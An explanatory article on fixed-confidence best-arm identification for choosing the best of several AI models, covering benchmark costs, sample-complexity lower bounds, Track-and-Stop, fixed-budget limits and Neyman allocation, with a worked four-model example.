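# Finding the best of several AI models with a stated error rate: best-arm identification, sampling allocation and stopping rules

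## The task of choosing one model with a stated error rate

Best-arm identification is the problem of finding which of several options has the highest average result when each trial is noisy and uses resources. The name comes from the multi-armed bandit, a mathematical model of a gambler who faces a row of slot machines with unknown payouts and can play only one at a time. Doctors comparing treatments face this problem, and so does anyone choosing among language models. Each model gets some questions right and others wrong, its true success rate is unknown, and each further answer costs money. In the fixed-confidence version, the chooser first states an acceptable chance of picking the wrong model, such as 5%, and then tries to decide with as few evaluations as possible.

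### What an evaluation costs

The usual way to choose a model is to run all the candidates on every question in a benchmark and take the one with the top score. This gets expensive with agents, which are models that work through a task in many steps using tools such as a web browser. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) compared 9 models on 9 agent benchmarks, running each configuration once. The 21,730 attempts at tasks cost about $40,000, or roughly $1.84 each. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) estimates that running each configuration eight times, which would reduce the effect of chance, would cost about $320,000.

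One run of one agent can also be expensive. GAIA is a benchmark for general AI assistants, with 165 public questions that call for reasoning, web browsing and tool use. Ndzomga (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, found that a single pass through these questions can cost as much as $2,829, before any discount for text the provider has cached. The leaderboard page *o3 Medium (April 2025)* lists the run behind this figure, in which OpenAI's o3 model, working inside a general-purpose agent program, cost $2,828.54 and got 28.48% of the questions right. Inside a different agent program, the same model cost $136.39 and got 32.73% right.

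Most runs cost much less than the record. Ndzomga's median for GAIA is $140 a run, or about 85 cents a question, though the cost per question ranged from 5 cents to $17.14 depending on the agent. The strongest current models are among the most expensive. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, averages $26.54 a task at its maximum setting, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. Artificial Analysis (2026) calculates this figure by dividing the total cost of running its Intelligence Index, a bundle of benchmarks, by the number of tasks.

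Paying for full runs does not always settle the choice either. On the leaderboard's page *GAIA Benchmark*, an agent using Claude Opus 4 High is first with 64.85%, and the same agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet High is second with 64.24%. On 165 questions, that is a difference of one correct answer, 107 against 106. The first run cost $666 and the second $122, and each model ran once. The two agents at the bottom of the table, 40 and 45 points behind the leader, also ran on all 165 questions.

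### Arms, pulls and gaps

In bandit problems, an *arm* is one of the candidates, here a model or a model with a given prompt and settings. The two o3 runs on GAIA used the same model with different agent programs, so they count as two arms, and they had different scores and very different prices. A *pull* is one evaluation of one arm, such as generating and grading one answer. The grader may be an answer key, a person, or another model acting as judge. A model judge's mistakes then need correcting.

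Each arm has a true *mean score*, its average over all the questions the chooser cares about. If those are exactly the benchmark's questions, a complete run gives the true mean. *Valid Best-Model Identification for LLM Evaluation via Low-Rank Factorization* (Tolochinsky, Tenzer and Romano, 2026) defines the mean over the benchmark's questions in this way. More often, the benchmark represents a larger pool of possible questions, and even a complete run gives only an estimate. An arm's *gap* is the best arm's true mean minus that arm's true mean.

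The following sections all use one example. Four models, A, B, C and D, answer questions from a large pool, and each answer is either right (1) or wrong (0). The chooser accepts an error probability of 0.05 and does not know the models' true accuracies, which appear below.

| Model | True accuracy | Gap to A | Standard deviation of one answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | none | 0.40 |
| B | 0.76 | 0.04 | 0.43 |
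| C | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| D | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.49 |

The last column follows from the formula for right-or-wrong results, √(p(1 − p)), where p is the accuracy. To simplify the arithmetic, the example uses 0.4 for all four models. This value is exact for A and slightly too low for the others, so real answer counts would be somewhat higher than those computed with it.

A procedure for finding the best arm has three parts. The *sampling rule* determines which arm to pull next. The *stopping rule* determines, after each result, whether there is enough evidence to stop. The final choice is usually the arm with the highest average so far. For example, *Best-arm Identification Algorithms for Multi-Armed Bandits in the Fixed Confidence Setting*, by Jamieson and Nowak, describes a family of methods called action elimination. These methods pull every remaining arm equally often, drop an arm once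 it is clearly worse than the leader, and stop when one arm remains. The number of pulls depends on random results, so it varies from one use to the next. Its expected value is called the *sample complexity*.

Sample complexity is the number of pulls, but pulls of different arms can differ in price. On GAIA, the most expensive agent cost over 300 times as much per question as the cheapest. Minimizing pulls is therefore not the same as minimizing cost, although a procedure that wastes few pulls will usually waste little money.

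### What the error rate promises

Write μ for the list of true means, i\* for the arm with the highest of them, and î for the arm that the procedure names. A procedure is *δ-correct* if

P(î ≠ i\*) ≤ δ for every μ that has a single best arm.

Jamieson and Nowak write the same condition as a supremum, requiring that the highest error probability over all such lists of means not exceed δ. The procedure must also eventually stop with probability one.

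A δ-correct rule must meet its stated error rate for every μ. A rule that always names A never errs in the running example, but it is not δ-correct, because it would always be wrong if B were better. No number of evaluations fixed in advance is enough either. Suppose A and B each answer 800 questions. The standard error of each average is 0.4/√800, and the standard error of their difference is √(2 × 0.16/800) = 0.02. B's true gap of 0.04 is two standard errors, so B comes out ahead by luck only about 2.3% of the time. But if B's true accuracy were 0.79, the gap would be half a standard error and B would come out ahead about 31% of the time. A δ-correct procedure has to keep sampling when the results are too close.

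The definition does not cover exact ties for the best arm, and when one occurs, a procedure that must find a single winner may never stop. The usual remedy is to accept an *ε-best* arm, one whose true mean is within a chosen margin ε of the highest.

δ is an upper limit on the probability, before any data come in, that the procedure will name the wrong model. It is easy to misread as the probability that a model already named is wrong. If a thousand teams used a 0.05-correct procedure on a thousand different sets of models, the expected number of wrong choices would be at most fifty. The limit covers all wrong answers together, so in the running example the probabilities of naming B, C and D add up to at most 5%.

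### Fixed confidence and its neighbours

In the *fixed-budget* setting, the number of pulls is set in advance, and the aim is to make the error probability as small as possible. PULSE, a method by Tolochinsky and colleagues, is designed for this setting. They gave it 540,800 model calls, repeated the experiment 500 times, and counted how often it found the true best model. It reached a 95% success rate with up to 46% fewer calls than UCB-E, the older bandit method on which it builds. The researchers could count successes because they already had every model's complete scores. A team comparing four new models would not have those scores, so it would end up with a sensible choice but no stated error rate. The theorem behind PULSE doesn't directly provide one, because it limits one of the method's settings by an amount that depends on the unknown gaps. A fixed-confidence procedure gives an error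 rate, but the number of calls it needs can't be known beforehand.

Estimating the score of every model is a third task, and it often takes more answers. Learning D's accuracy to within a standard error of 0.01 takes 1,600 answers from D, while ruling D out as the winner takes far fewer. In a study of agent benchmarks, Ndzomga used an agent's results on a subset of tasks to predict its full-benchmark score and its rank. With the best task-selection method in each test, the rank correlation stayed between 0.90 and 0.96, where 1 means an identical order. The share of variation in scores that the predictions explained fell from 0.90 to 0.54 when the agents under test came from random splits of the data. Ranking therefore needs much less evidence than scoring, but a good overall ranking can still put the wrong model first. In the hardest of his tests, about one pair of agents in ten came out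 in the wrong order. Pairs with close scores are most at risk, and the top two models may be such a pair.

Most research on bandits has a fourth aim, to keep *regret* low. Chen, Lv and Xie (2026), in *A Component-Based Survey of Interactions Between Large Language Models and Multi-Armed Bandits*, define regret as the performance gap between the learner's choices and a benchmark, typically the best fixed arm. This aim suits a company that routes live customer requests among several models, because each request sent to a weaker model gives a customer a worse answer. Such a system should send most of its traffic to the apparent leader. Jamieson and Nowak point out that this is a poor way to run a test. With just two arms, it is reasonable to sample both equally, but methods designed to keep regret low pull the better arm far more often. In the running example, splitting 1,600 answers evenly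 between A and B gives a standard error of 0.02 for the difference. If A gets 1,500 of them and B only 100, the standard error is 0.041, about twice as large.

### Where the problem came from

Two lines of work in mid-century statistics led to the modern problem. The first was a theory of when to stop sampling in a choice between two hypotheses. Abraham Wald developed the sequential probability ratio test during the Second World War and published it in 1945. After each observation, the tester computes the ratio of the data's probability under one hypothesis to its probability under the other, and stops as soon as this ratio crosses an upper or a lower boundary. The tester's acceptable error rates determine the boundaries. In 1948 Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved that no test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average.

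Robert Bechhofer's 1954 work on choosing the best of several populations founded the field of ranking and selection. His procedure takes a sample of the same size from each population and picks the one with the highest average. The experimenter sets a margin, and the procedure guarantees a correct choice with the stated probability whenever the best population leads by at least that much. For four arms with standard deviation 0.4, a margin of 0.04 and an error rate of 5%, it requires about 850 answers per arm, or 3,400 in all. The guarantee does not apply if the true lead is smaller than the margin, and most of the sample is unnecessary if the lead is much larger. Bechhofer published a sequential version in 1958, and in 1964 Edward Paulson published a procedure that drops weak populations during sampling.

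Eyal Even-Dar, Shie Mannor and Yishay Mansour introduced the bandit formulation in 2002. Their successive elimination procedure needs no margin and works for any set of means with a single best arm. Jamieson and Nowak give its sample complexity as of the order of the sum of (1/Δ²) log(n/Δ²) over all arms except the best, where Δ is the arm's gap and n is the number of arms. The procedure therefore needs more samples when the gaps are smaller. In the running example, 1/Δ² is 625 for B, 100 for C and 25 for D, so most of the difficulty comes from B, the closest rival.

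### Equal testing in the running example

Suppose the chooser collects 800 answers from each of the four models, 3,200 in all. The standard error of the difference between any two averages is again 0.02, so B trails A by two standard errors, C by five and D by ten. Nearly all the risk of a wrong choice comes from B. Now suppose the chooser stops testing C after 150 answers and D after 50. Their averages are much less precise, but both models trail A by wide margins. The table gives the chance that each rival outscores A under the two plans, treating the averages as normally distributed.

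| Model | Answers, equal plan | Chance of outscoring A | Answers, trimmed plan | Chance of outscoring A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 800 | | 800 | |
| B | 800 | 2.3% | 800 | 2.3% |
| C | 800 | 0.00003% | 150 | 0.25% |
| D | 800 | practically 0 | 50 | 0.03% |
| Total | 3,200 | about 2.3% | 1,800 | at most 2.6% |

The trimmed plan uses 44% fewer answers and raises the chance of error by about a quarter of a percentage point. It saves about $1,200 at 85 cents an answer, the median on GAIA, and would save about $37,000 at Claude Fable 5.2's $26.54 a task. The numbers 150 and 50 are convenient guesses, and other divisions may do better.

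The trimmed plan relies on knowing in advance which models are weak. If C's true accuracy were 0.82, C would be the best of the four, but with only 150 answers from C, the plan would rank A above it about 29% of the time. Equal testing would make that mistake about 16% of the time, which is also far above 5%. To save answers safely, a procedure has to identify the weak models from the answers it collects.

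## The fewest evaluations that any reliable procedure can use

The trimmed plan in the previous section used 1,800 answers, but it worked only because the chooser already knew which models were weak. A δ-correct procedure has to work without that knowledge, which requires some minimum number of answers on average, however it samples. Before it names A, it has to collect enough evidence to rule out every possible case in which another model is best. Most of the answers are needed to rule out the cases that are almost the same as the true one.

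### How quickly evidence builds up

Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time, and someone wants to show that it is not fair. Heads is 0.6/0.5 = 1.2 times as probable with this coin as with a fair one, and tails is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 times as probable. Multiplying the ratios for all the tosses gives the likelihood ratio, which Wald's sequential test tracks. Adding their logarithms is easier (logarithms here and below are natural). Each head adds 0.182 and each tail subtracts 0.223, so a toss adds 0.6 × 0.182 − 0.4 × 0.223, or about 0.020, on average.

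This average is the *Kullback-Leibler divergence*, or KL divergence, of the fair coin from the true one. For a true heads probability p and an alternative q, the formula is

kl(p, q) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

After 150 tosses the total is about 3, so the results are about 20 times as probable with the 60% coin as with a fair one. A coin that lands heads 90% of the time has a KL divergence of 0.368 from a fair coin and reaches the same total in about 8 tosses. The KL divergence also depends on which of the two coins is being tossed. If the coin is fair and the alternative is 90% heads, the divergence is 0.511, because the fair coin often lands tails, which would be rare with the alternative.

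For normally distributed scores with standard deviation σ, each score adds d²/(2σ²) to the evidence on average, where d is the difference between the true mean and the alternative mean. Halving d therefore cuts the evidence per score to a quarter. The running example uses this formula with σ = 0.4.

### The evidence that a δ-correct procedure needs

Kaufmann, Cappé and Garivier (2014), in *On the Complexity of Best-Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandit Models*, proved an inequality that holds for every δ-correct procedure and every alternative world in which a different arm is the best:

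Σ E[Nₐ] × KL(μₐ, λₐ) ≥ kl(δ, 1 − δ).

The sum runs over the arms. E[Nₐ] is the expected number of pulls of arm a, μₐ is its true mean, and λₐ is its mean in the alternative world. The left side is the average evidence the procedure collects against that world. The right side depends only on δ and equals 2.65 when δ is 0.05.

Statisticians call this a change-of-measure argument because it compares the probability of one event in two worlds. Let L be the log-likelihood ratio of all the answers when the procedure stops. Each answer from arm a adds KL(μₐ, λₐ) to L on average, so the expected value of L is the left side of the inequality, even though the number of answers depends on the results.

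The procedure must name A at least 95% of the time in the true world and at most 5% of the time in the alternative world, where A is not the best. In the least demanding case, exactly 95% and 5%, this outcome is 19 times as probable in the true world as in the alternative. When the procedure names A, the data must therefore favor the true world by at least log 19 = 2.94 on average. In the remaining 5% of cases the procedure names another model, and the data may favor the alternative by up to 2.94 on average. The overall average is then at least 0.95 × 2.94 − 0.05 × 2.94 = 2.65. As δ gets smaller, this number rises and approaches log(1/δ).

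The argument makes no assumption about how the procedure picks the next model or decides to stop, so it also applies to methods not yet invented.

### Two models

Suppose only A and B are being compared, with true accuracies of 0.80 and 0.76. The procedure has to rule out every case in which B is better, and some are harder to rule out than others. In one case, A's accuracy is still 0.80 and B's is just above it. Only B's answers provide evidence against this case, and each adds 0.04²/(2 × 0.16) = 0.005, so the procedure needs at least 2.65/0.005 = 530 answers from B. By the same reasoning, it needs at least 530 answers from A to rule out the case where B's accuracy is still 0.76 and A's is just below it, for a total of at least 1,060.

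The case is harder when both models are at 0.78, halfway between their original values, with B very slightly ahead. Each answer from either model then adds only 0.02²/(2 × 0.16) = 0.00125, so the procedure needs at least 2.65/0.00125 = 2,120 answers.

If one model's scores are noisier than the other's, the hardest meeting point lies nearer the less noisy model, at the place where an answer from either model adds the same evidence. That amount is Δ²/(2(σ₁ + σ₂)²), where Δ is the gap. Writing τ for the total number of answers, this gives the general result of Kaufmann and colleagues for two normally distributed arms with known noise:

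E[τ] ≥ (2(σ₁ + σ₂)²/Δ²) × kl(δ, 1 − δ).

In the example this is 800 × 2.65 = 2,120, as before. The exact calculation for right-or-wrong answers, without the approximation σ = 0.4, gives about 2,270. Kaufmann and colleagues also found a procedure for normal scores whose number of evaluations gets arbitrarily close to the bound as δ shrinks, so no one can improve the bound's constant factor.

In the previous section, 1,600 answers were enough to put A ahead of B 97.7% of the time, and someone who accepts a 5% error rate would need only 541 answers from each model, or 1,082 in all. Those figures don't contradict this result, because a plan of fixed size has a higher error rate when the gap is smaller and so is never δ-correct. The table compares how many answers different guarantees require when the true gap is 0.04.

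| Design | Answers in total |
|---|---|
| Sequential test when the chooser knows the two accuracies but not which model has which | at least 530 |
| Fixed-size test that picks the higher average, with 5% error only if the gap is 0.04 or more | 1,082 |
| Any δ-correct procedure | at least 2,120 |
| Fixed-size test with 5% error either way | 4,330 |

The 530 in the first row is low because there is only one alternative to rule out, that the two models' accuracies are swapped. In that alternative, each model's accuracy changes by the full gap instead of half of it, so each answer gives four times as much evidence. Not knowing the accuracies therefore quadruples the minimum.

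The test in the last row names a winner only if the two averages differ by more than 0.02. It has at most a 5% chance of naming the worse model, however close the two are, and at most a 5% chance of failing to name A when A leads by 0.04. It uses all 4,330 answers even if the gap is 0.20, and it often ends without a winner if the gap is small. A δ-correct procedure can stop early on easy cases and continue on hard ones, and the lower bound allows it to use about half as many answers at a gap of 0.04.

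In simulations, Kaufmann and colleagues found that sequential procedures usually needed about twice as many answers on average as a fixed-size experiment with the same actual error rate. They need the extra answers because their guarantee holds for every gap between the models.

### Several models

With more than two models, each rival gives rise to its own set of alternative worlds, and one stream of answers has to rule them all out. Garivier and Kaufmann (2016), in *Optimal Best Arm Identification with Fixed Confidence*, showed how to combine these requirements. For any δ-correct procedure,

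E[τ] ≥ T\*(μ) × kl(δ, 1 − δ), where 1/T\*(μ) = max over w of min over λ of Σ wₐ KL(μₐ, λₐ).

Here w is a list of shares, one for each model, that add up to 1, and λ ranges over all the alternatives in which another model is the best. T\*(μ) is the *characteristic time*, the number of answers needed, at the best shares, to collect one unit of evidence against the alternative that is hardest to rule out.

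Dividing the expected number of answers from each model by the expected total gives the procedure's shares. The earlier inequality holds for every alternative, including the one against which those shares produce the least evidence. That least amount of evidence cannot exceed the maximum over w, so the bound follows.

The formula describes a game between two players. The sampler announces what share of the answers will come from each model. The opponent sees the shares and picks, from the possible worlds where a different model is best, the one that the answers will take longest to rule out. The sampler chooses the shares to make that time as short as possible.

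Suppose the sampler in the running example gives each of the four models a quarter of the answers. To make a given rival the winner, the opponent does best to move A's and that rival's true scores to their midpoint and leave the other two unchanged. Only the answers from A and that rival, half of the total, then help rule out this alternative.

| Opponent's choice of winner | Where the rival meets A | Evidence per answer |
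|---|---|---|
| B | 0.78 | 0.0006 |
| C | 0.75 | 0.0039 |
| D | 0.70 | 0.0156 |

The opponent picks B, and the sampler needs 1,600 answers for each unit of evidence, or about 4,240 in all. Most of the answers from C and D are wasted, so the sampler can gain by moving them to A and B. It can't move all of them, because if C got no answers, the opponent would raise C above 0.80, and no amount of testing A, B and D would reveal it. Garivier and Kaufmann proved that the best allocation gives every arm some of the answers and makes all the rivals equally hard to rule out.

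With the best shares, which a later section works out, the characteristic time is about 843 and the minimum is about 2,230 answers, only 5% more than for A and B alone. Those answers would cost roughly $1,900 at 85 cents each, or about $59,000 at Claude Fable 5.2's average cost per task.

For three or more models the characteristic time has no simple formula, but it can be estimated when scores are normally distributed with equal noise. Garivier and Kaufmann showed that it then lies between H and 2H, where H is the sum of 2σ²/Δ² over all the models and the best model is given the runner-up's gap. In the running example, A and B each contribute 0.32/0.0016 = 200, C contributes 32 and D contributes 8, so H is 440. The characteristic time is therefore between 440 and 880, and the minimum number of answers is between about 1,170 and 2,330. Both are near the top of their ranges because B is the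 only close rival. With only two models, the characteristic time is exactly 2H.

Researchers already knew that difficulty grows with the sum of the inverse squared gaps, and Jamieson and Nowak trace a lower bound of this form to 2004. But they lacked usable constants. LUCB, a procedure from 2012, alternates between the current leader and the rival with the highest upper confidence bound. Kaufmann and colleagues cite a guarantee for it of 292 times the sum of 1/Δ², times log(1/δ), which comes to about 1.2 million answers for the four models. LUCB needs far fewer in practice, so the figure is of little use for planning a budget.

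### What the gap and the error rate cost

The bound is the product of the characteristic time, which depends on the models and grows with the inverse square of the gap, and kl(δ, 1 − δ), which depends on the stated error rate and grows only logarithmically as that rate shrinks. The table gives the minimum expected number of answers for two models with σ = 0.4.

| Gap | δ = 0.10 | δ = 0.05 | δ = 0.01 | δ = 0.001 |
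|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 56 | 85 | 144 | 221 |
| 0.10 | 225 | 339 | 576 | 882 |
| 0.04 | 1,410 | 2,120 | 3,600 | 5,510 |
| 0.02 | 5,620 | 8,480 | 14,400 | 22,100 |
| 0.01 | 22,500 | 33,900 | 57,600 | 88,200 |

Cutting the error rate from 5% to 0.1% makes mistakes fifty times rarer and takes 2.6 times as many answers, while halving the gap takes four times as many. Someone who can collect enough answers to settle a gap of 0.04 at a 5% error rate can therefore become much more certain with a modest number of extra answers, but settling a gap of 0.01 at the same error rate would take 16 times as many.

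The top two agents on the GAIA leaderboard got 107 and 106 of the 165 questions right. If those fractions were their true accuracies on a large pool of similar questions, and each answer were independent of the others, a δ-correct procedure with δ = 0.05 would need at least 132,000 answers. At the prices of the two original runs, that would cost over $300,000. Asking both agents the same questions can reduce the number, as a later section explains, but a gap this small is rarely worth resolving.

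### Where the bound is loose

The theorem holds for every δ, but a procedure may not be able to reach the minimum. Garivier and Kaufmann proved that their own procedure, Track-and-Stop, reaches it in the limit as δ goes to 0. Track-and-Stop estimates the best shares from the answers so far and steers the sampling towards them. When δ is very small, the test runs so long that the extra evaluations needed to learn the shares hardly matter, but they do matter at the error rates people use in practice.

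In their own experiments, they set δ at 0.1 and tested four right-or-wrong arms with true means of 0.50, 0.45, 0.43 and 0.40. The formula gives a minimum of about 1,740 pulls. Over 3,000 repetitions, the better of two versions of Track-and-Stop used 3,968 pulls on average, about 2.3 times the minimum. A version of LUCB that uses KL divergence in its confidence bounds used 8,437, and a method that pulls all surviving arms equally often used 9,590. The formula thus indicated the scale of the problem, but the minimum was too low to use as a budget.

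Some of the extra evaluations are needed because the stopping rule has to allow for the chooser checking the results many times. The rest are needed to learn where to sample, since a real chooser has to estimate the right shares from noisy answers, whereas the game assumes they are known from the start. In *The Simulator*, Simchowitz, Jamieson and Recht (2017) studied the evaluations needed for this learning at moderate error rates. They proved that, for a bandit problem in which the arms' means obey known constraints, substantially more evaluations are needed than the theory for vanishing δ would suggest. In *Non-Asymptotic Analysis of (Sticky) Track-and-Stop*, Poiani, Bernasconi and Celli (2025) later gave the first guarantees for Track-and-Stop that hold at a fixed δ.

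The most complete result for moderate error rates is recent. Yao, Zhao and Zhou (2026), in *Gap Entropy and Almost Instance-Wise Optimal Best-Arm Identification*, proved two conjectures that Lijie Chen and Jian Li made in 2016, with a computer-checked proof. Aronow and colleagues proved them independently in the same month. For any δ below 0.1, the least achievable cost is of the order of

H′ × (log(1/δ) + gap entropy),

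where H′ is the sum of 1/Δ² over the rivals only, for scores with a standard deviation of 1. Gap entropy measures how evenly the difficulty is spread over gaps of different sizes. To compute it, sort the rivals into groups whose gaps are within a factor of two of each other, find each group's share of H′, and take the Shannon entropy of the shares. It is zero if all the rivals are in one group. If ten groups contribute equally, it is log 10, or 2.3, because the sampler has to find out which groups matter.

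In the running example, B, C and D fall into separate groups with 83%, 13% and 3% of the total. The gap entropy is 0.53, compared with 3.0 for log(1/δ) at δ = 0.05, so learning where to sample should add relatively few answers for these four models. It would add more for a hundred prompts with gaps of every size. The result describes how the number of answers grows, but it can't replace the characteristic time for calculating that number, because the constants in the upper bound are large and Yao and colleagues did not try to reduce them.

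A single procedure that works on every problem also needs slightly more evaluations, because the gap Δ between the top two arms is not known in advance. The number of extra evaluations is of the order of (1/Δ²) log log(1/Δ). The double logarithm grows slowly, from about 1.2 at Δ = 0.04 to 1.5 at Δ = 0.01.

### Why a fixed budget has no equivalent

Degenne (2023), in *On the Existence of a Complexity in Fixed Budget Bandit Identification*, defines what it means for a problem's difficulty to be known. There must be a formula that no procedure can beat on any set of arms, and a single procedure that matches it on every set. In the fixed-confidence setting, the characteristic time meets this definition as δ goes to 0.

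For two normally distributed arms with known noise, the same holds when the chooser fixes the number of pulls in advance, and the two settings are equally difficult. Qin (2022) asked in *Open Problem* whether such a formula exists in general for a fixed budget. Degenne showed that none exists for two arms whose results are either right or wrong, or for normally distributed arms if there are enough of them, though the proof for normally distributed arms needed about 380 billion arms.

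Goldberger (2026), in *Fundamental Limitations of Fixed-Budget Best-Arm Identification*, closed the gap and proved that no formula exists for three or more arms. The paper compares procedures with an oracle that knows the true means and sets the best share of pulls for each arm in advance. With four normally distributed arms, every procedure needs about 30% more pulls than the oracle on some set of means to reach the same very small error probability. The proof constructs several problems that are easy to confuse with one baseline problem. Distinguishing the baseline from one of them takes many pulls of the first two arms, distinguishing it from another takes many pulls of the third arm, and so on. The procedure has to divide a limited budget before it can tell which problem is the real one.

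The penalty is modest for a handful of models. *Fixed Budget is No Harder Than Fixed Confidence in Best-Arm Identification* (2026) shows that finding the best arm with a fixed budget is no harder than with fixed confidence, up to logarithmic factors. Even so, the fixed-budget setting has no equivalent of the lower bound of 2,230 answers in the running example. With fixed confidence, a single procedure can approach such a bound on every problem as the error rate shrinks.

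## Neyman allocation: sampling in proportion to noise

The lower bound for two models contains the factor (σ₁ + σ₂)², where σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations of the two models' scores. A procedure can reach that bound only if it divides the answers between the models in the ratio σ₁ to σ₂, so a model whose scores have twice the standard deviation gets twice as many answers. Statisticians call this rule *Neyman allocation*, after Jerzy Neyman, who published it in 1934. An evaluator can also use it to divide answers among easy and hard questions, where it often saves more answers.

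### Neyman's derivation

Neyman's paper, *On the Two Different Aspects of the Representative Method*, is about choosing a sample to represent a whole population. In stratified sampling, the surveyor divides the population into groups, called strata, and draws a random sample from each. The surveyor then combines the group averages, weighting each by the group's share of the population. The surveyor must also decide how many people to draw from each group.

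Let W be a group's share of the population, σ its standard deviation and m the number of people sampled from it. If the samples are small compared with the groups, the variance of the combined average is

V = Σ W²σ²/m,

where the sum runs over the groups. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives the smallest possible V. For any two lists of numbers a and b, (Σ a²)(Σ b²) ≥ (Σ ab)², and the two sides are equal only if the lists are proportional to each other. Let a be Wσ/√m and let b be √m. Then Σ b² is the total sample size n, and each product ab is Wσ, so

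V × n ≥ (Σ Wσ)².

The right side is the same however the surveyor divides the sample, so V can never be smaller than (Σ Wσ)²/n. V reaches this minimum when Wσ/√m is proportional to √m, so m must be proportional to Wσ. The surveyor should therefore sample each group in proportion to its size times its standard deviation.

Suppose 70% of the questions in the running example are easy for model A, which gets 95% of them right and 45% of the others. Its overall accuracy is still 0.80. The table shows how many answers each of three methods needs to estimate this accuracy equally well.

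| Method | Share of answers on hard questions | Answers needed |
|---|---|---|
| Random questions from the whole pool | about 30% | 1,000 |
| Each group in proportion to its size | 30% | 672 |
| Neyman allocation | 49% | 569 |

Most of the saving comes from knowing the size of each group, which removes the chance of drawing too many easy questions. Neyman allocation adds to the saving by moving answers from the easy questions, where A's results are predictable, to the hard ones.

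### Two models

To compare two models, the evaluator needs a precise estimate of the difference between their averages. Its variance is σ₁²/n₁ + σ₂²/n₂, where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of answers from each model. This has the same form as V with both weights equal to one, so the best split is in the ratio σ₁ to σ₂ and the smallest variance is (σ₁ + σ₂)²/n. An equal split gives 2(σ₁² + σ₂²)/n. To reach the same precision, Neyman allocation therefore needs this fraction of the answers that an equal split needs:

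(σ₁ + σ₂)² / (2(σ₁² + σ₂²)).

The fraction is 1 when the two models are equally noisy. It approaches its lower limit of one half when one model's scores hardly vary, because an equal split then uses half its answers on a model whose average is already clear.

The split that gives the most precise difference is also the best one for finding the better model, provided that the scores are normally distributed. In the game from the previous section, if the sampler gives the models shares w₁ and w₂ of the answers, the opponent's best choice leaves the sampler with

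Δ²/(2(σ₁²/w₁ + σ₂²/w₂))

units of evidence per answer. The sum in the inner brackets is n times the variance of the difference, so the shares that minimize the variance also maximize the evidence. With three or more models this no longer works, because the rule ignores how far each model is behind the leader.

### Right-or-wrong scores

The saving depends on how much the two noise levels differ, and the table gives it for five pairs of models. In the first pair, a judge grades each answer on a scale from 0 to 1, and one model's grades vary much more than the other's. The other four pairs have right-or-wrong scores, whose standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)).

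| Pair | Standard deviations | Noisier model's share | Answers saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graded answers | 0.40 and 0.10 | 80% | 26% |
| Accuracies 0.99 and 0.95 | 0.10 and 0.22 | 69% | 12% |
| Accuracies 0.90 and 0.50 | 0.30 and 0.50 | 63% | 6% |
| A and D (0.80 and 0.60) | 0.40 and 0.49 | 55% | 1% |
| A and B (0.80 and 0.76) | 0.40 and 0.43 | 52% | 0.1% |

Accuracy has little effect on noise over most of its range. Between accuracies of 0.2 and 0.8, the standard deviation only varies from 0.4 to 0.5, so Neyman allocation saves at most about 1.2% of the answers an equal split needs. Models with very different accuracies can have different noise, but they are easy to tell apart. For accuracies of 0.90 and 0.50, the minimum number of answers at a 5% error rate is about 21 with the best split and 22 or 23 with an equal split. Models with similar accuracies need many more answers, but they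 have almost the same noise. For A and B, Neyman allocation saves two or three answers out of about 2,270.

An evaluator comparing two models on a right-or-wrong benchmark can therefore give them equal numbers of answers and lose almost nothing. The main exception is when both models score close to 100%. Kaufmann and colleagues also concluded that equal sampling is optimal or close to it for two right-or-wrong arms, and that unequal sampling helps when normally distributed scores have different variances.

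Qin asked whether any other procedure is never worse than equal sampling, judged by how quickly the error probability falls as the budget grows. With fixed confidence the answer was already yes, since the procedures that are optimal for very small δ are never worse than equal sampling in that limit. For a fixed budget and two right-or-wrong arms, Wang, Ariu and Proutiere (2023), in *On Universally Optimal Algorithms for A/B Testing*, proved the stronger result that no procedure does at least as well as equal sampling on every pair of accuracies and better on at least one. A procedure that does better on 0.90 against 0.50 must therefore do worse on some other pair. They showed that any procedure at least as good as equal sampling everywhere is in a class they call consistent and stable, then proved a lower bound on the error of every procedure in that class and showed that equal sampling reaches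 it.

### Models with different prices

Differences in price between models can matter much more than differences in noise. If an answer from a model costs c, the evaluator wants the smallest variance for a given total cost Σ cn instead of a given number of answers. The same Cauchy–Schwarz argument, with b = √(cn), shows that the best n is proportional to σ/√c. A model that costs four times as much per answer as another with the same noise should therefore get half as many answers. *TS-Neyman* (Morikawa, Pervin and Kim, 2026) gives the corresponding formula for groups of questions, Nσ/√c, where N is the size of the group.

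The two o3 runs on GAIA cost $17.14 and $0.83 a question, and their noise was about the same because both got about 30% of the questions right. Under the rule, the cheaper agent gives 4.7 answers for each answer from the more expensive one. For the same precision, this costs 31% less than collecting equal numbers of answers, while adjusting for noise alone would save almost nothing.

### When the noise is unknown

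The calculations so far use the true standard deviations, which an evaluator doesn't know beforehand. The usual solution is a pilot, in which the evaluator collects a few answers from each model, estimates the two standard deviations, and uses their ratio to divide the remaining answers between the models.

A split based on a small pilot can be worse than an equal split. Cai and Rafi (2022), in *On the Performance of the Neyman Allocation with Small Pilots*, studied experiments in which the pilot stays the same size while the main experiment grows. A large main experiment doesn't correct a bad estimate from the pilot, because it uses the same wrong proportions throughout. They found that the pilot-based split is worse than an equal one whenever the true ratio of the standard deviations is close enough to 1. With normally distributed scores, this happens for any ratio between 0.70 and 1.43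 when the pilot has 20 samples, ten for each arm, and between 0.81 and 1.23 when it has 50.

The loss is usually small for scores like these. In Cai and Rafi's simulations with equal noise, the variance was 2.9% higher than with an equal split for a pilot of 20, and 1.5% higher for a pilot of 50. Small errors in the split matter little because the variance changes slowly near its minimum. If two models are equally noisy, dividing the answers 60 to 40 takes only about 4% more answers than dividing them evenly for the same precision.

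Scores with occasional extreme values are a bigger problem, because a small pilot gives a poor estimate of how often the extremes occur. In simulations with such scores, a pilot of 20 raised the variance by 17% to 26% when the arms were equally noisy. Across all possible distributions, the rule can at best halve the variance but can increase it without limit. Cai and Rafi therefore advise against using the rule with a small pilot if the arms are probably about equally noisy or the scores have extreme values.

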